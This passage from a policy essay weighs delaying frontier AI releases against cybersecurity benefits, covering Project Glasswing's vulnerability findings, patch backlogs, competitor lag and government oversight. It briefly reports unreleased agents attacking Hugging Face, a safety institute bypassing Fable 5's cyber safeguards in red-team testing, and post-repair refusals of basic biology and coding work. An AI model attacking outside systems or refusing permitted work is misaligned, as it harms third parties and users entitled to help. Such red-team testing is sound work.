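The figure in the second row is about the size of the damage from NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack that the White House called the most destructive and costly in history. An accident on that scale would not justify delaying every frontier model by a month, so the economic case for universal review depends on the risk of disasters worse than any cyberattack so far.

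The 2% is a pessimistic guess. With 20 releases a year, it would mean a $100 billion accident about every two and a half years. If the chance is 0.2%, or one such accident every 25 years, reviewing every model prevents only $0.1 billion of harm per model, less than the $0.2 billion cost of even the cheaper delay. But with a screen that works, each review prevents $1 billion of harm, five times the cost of that delay.

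## What delay does to security

Delaying a model's public release can improve security if defenders get the model during the delay, because they can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally good tool. This works only if defenders finish the repairs in time, nobody else gets access to the model, and no other developer gives attackers an equally capable one first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, is the best test of the idea so far.

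### What the early users found

Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes how Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

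In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic accepts that ordinary models can find large numbers of flaws. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold jump is hard to explain by effort alone. Mythos models also have a clearer lead in turning flaws into working attacks than in finding them, and that ability matters more to an attacker.

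The delay also gave Anthropic time to build safeguards. In May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. It released Fable 5 on June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

By November 2, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The company had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and the maintainers had fixed 629 of those, or about 12%.

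VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the lower number covers findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the higher one includes flaws that maintainers fixed without answering the report. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its tone.

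Even the higher number implies a slow pace. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 fixes on the same dashboard in early September, so maintainers had since fixed about 26 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need more than three years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November.

Some of those reports need no fix. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them. Someone still has to spend time ruling out each false alarm. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and the company has a backlog too. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding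 service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

Companies that pay engineers to maintain their own code do much better at patching. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A longer delay therefore helps a bank more than it helps a volunteer, who mainly needs paid help. Ten full-time engineers who each fixed five flaws a week would nearly triple the pace of open-source patching and clear the backlog in a little over a year.

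Attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws so far. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This may mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them first, which is the purpose of the head start. It is weak evidence about the thousands of unpublished flaws.

The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details, but EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. The shorter deadline should make maintainers work faster. If they can't meet it, though, attackers will learn about flaws that haven't been fixed.

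### Keeping access from leaking

Wider access lets more defenders work at once but gives attackers more ways in. If each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use its account, the chance that at least one does so within three months is about 14% with 50 partners (1 − 0.999^150) and about 45% with 200.

Anthropic chose to accept more of this risk. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported the expansion of Glasswing in June. By October, the company had merged Glasswing with another program into three tiers of access for defenders (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

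A stolen account does less damage than stolen weights, because the developer can close it. Anthropic's *Security* page summarizes a September report on operations the company disrupted over eight months, in which attackers tried to use Claude. But attackers can also buy access to closed models from resellers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

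The British agency saw faster and cheaper attacks rather than new kinds of attack, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. So holding back the most capable new model would probably have stopped few of them.

### How long the lead lasts

Other American companies caught up with Mythos Preview quickly. On June 26, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. That was within the usual 90-day disclosure period. Defenders kept their lead because Sol had safeguards and was at first available only to selected partners. An equally capable open-weight model would be more dangerous because attackers could remove its safeguards.

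There are several estimates of how far such models trail, though none measures hacking ability specifically. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, which works from benchmark scores, put the average lag at about seven months for Chinese models in early 2026, and at about three months for open-weight models in late 2025. Each lag implies a different date for an equivalent to Mythos Preview:

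| Estimate | Lag | Equivalent due |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | About 3 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | About 7 months | November 2026 |
| Amodei, Chinese models | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |

By most of these estimates, the head start that began in April has already ended or soon will. Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and could have reasons to present the lead as either large or fragile. Benchmark averages may understate how far Chinese models lag in hacking if their developers have put more effort into the popular tests than into finding software flaws.

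The lag limits how long a delay is useful:

time to fix flaws = lag until attackers have an equal model − wait before defenders get this one

Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and the industry usually allows users another 45 days to install a patch before publishing the details, for a total of about 59 days. If the lag is three months and the government keeps the model for the first 30 days, defenders have only 60 days left, so they could protect users against flaws they found on the first day but hardly any others. If the lag is seven months, the same 30-day hold leaves them about 180 days.

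The American framework is poorly designed for giving defenders a head start. The June order gives the government 30 days with the model before trusted partners receive it, which shortens their head start unless the agencies pass on the flaws they find. Agencies could instead test the model while a few defenders are already using it.

### Defenders outside the chosen group

OpenAI objected to government-controlled access partly because it expected GPT-5.6 Sol to help defenders more than attackers, since the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. During the 12-day preview, a hospital outside the chosen group had to defend itself with an older model against criminals who could use any open model.

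The objection is strong against a long delay but weaker against one of 12 days, because older models still found many flaws and few hospitals could have reorganized their security work that quickly. OpenAI also used the preview to check whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, a problem that would have affected far more defenders after a full launch.

The June order against Anthropic is harder to defend on these grounds. It cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 as well as the public's access to Fable 5, so for two weeks the delay gave defenders no head start with the new model.

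### Delaying release doesn't delay capability

Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to prepare for hackers, but it does little about dangers inside the company that built it, such as the unreleased OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. While the public waits, the developer can keep using the model to write code, run experiments and build the next one. The government may use it too. The delay might slow progress slightly by reducing the developer's revenue.

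In November, Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, assuming research and development continue during that time (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The estimate comes from a model of how AI speeds up AI research, and the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

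On those figures, a day without pretraining sets progress back by only about an hour and a half. Researchers can still improve their methods and test ideas on smaller models, so they start the big run later but with better techniques. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay would help a competitor considerably without giving researchers much time to solve alignment.

Amodei proposes waiting periods before a much stronger model may be used to help build the next one. These have a larger effect because they apply repeatedly. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delay is limited because research continues with the best model already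 in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

| What the developer delays | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research use of each new model, by 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| Internal research use of each new model, by 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The table gives Lifland's medians, and the possible results range widely around them. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Nobody can check such a model against past cases of AI automating its own research, so the ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the number of days.

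Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Effects on allies

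The June shutdown gave other countries a reason to secure their own AI, as some European lawmakers noted. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that these countries will build frontier models themselves or turn to less restrictive partners.

Europe's plans predate the shutdown. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The June order gave supporters of such projects a strong example to cite, but independence is expensive, and a European data center that uses American-designed chips would still depend on US export policy.

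More independent developers would also make American delays less useful. Mistral, the leading French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models. If it or a similar company caught up with the frontier, a delay in Washington would give defenders less extra time. If customers switched to Chinese suppliers, as RANE fears, American developers would also no longer be able to watch those customers' accounts for attacks.

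Delay also puts shared testing at risk. Britain's AI Security Institute got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours, and a second team can add results like this. If two teams work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a serious weakness, having both test raises the chance that at least one finds it from 60% to 84% (1 − 0.4²).

Taken literally, the June order's ban on foreign nationals covered the British testers. No public evidence connects the ban to the institute's lack of early access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Still, an export rule could easily protect this cooperation by exempting testers who work for the governments of named allies.

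### How unclear standards weaken security

Unclear standards could discourage companies from telling the government about problems. The withdrawal of Fable 5 began with a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. Another developer that finds a narrow jailbreak might see a 5% chance that reporting it will lead to a similar shutdown. If the shutdown cost as much as Anthropic's direct loss, roughly estimated earlier at $350 million, the expected cost of reporting would be $17.5 million, while quietly fixing the jailbreak would cost almost nothing. A published rule allowing seven days for a repair before any restriction would give the developer much less reason to hide the problem.

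There is little evidence that developers have concealed dangerous results. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relays a Politico report that companies were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser who works with leading AI companies described them as "walking on eggshells". This shows that companies were reluctant to ask questions, but not that they hid dangerous results. Developers also have reasons to report such results, including California's incident law and the risk that somebody else will report the problem first.

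Without a standard, officials also don't know how much evidence they need before acting. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Commerce acted on a company's tip before the government could have had its classified testing process running. CISA, which shares responsibility for that process, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that the administration had not hired the necessary experts and was running an "almost vibes-based" system. He also described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was an exaggeration, since within two weeks the government had cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

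Even a better standard would leave some doubt. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, but would still rather give the government power to block models than trust companies to weigh risks to the public. That seems reasonable for an emergency. Giving officials that power makes it more important to record what they knew, because they will sometimes be wrong.

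Engineers also need a target, and Anthropic had to repair Fable without a published one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that days after the model returned, some users complained of new restrictions on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions. If a classifier also stops defenders from examining their own code, it undoes some of the security it adds.

The pressure on Anthropic produced some benefits. The repair probably added little, since weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic's promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share threat reports could matter more, because they may reveal attacks that also affect other developers. But officials already had access to Fable before its launch, so part of the settlement formalized existing cooperation. The promises also bind only Anthropic, and the government's main way to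 enforce them is another shutdown. A rule requiring all developers to report this information, with a guaranteed period for repairs, could get it without making them afraid to provide it.
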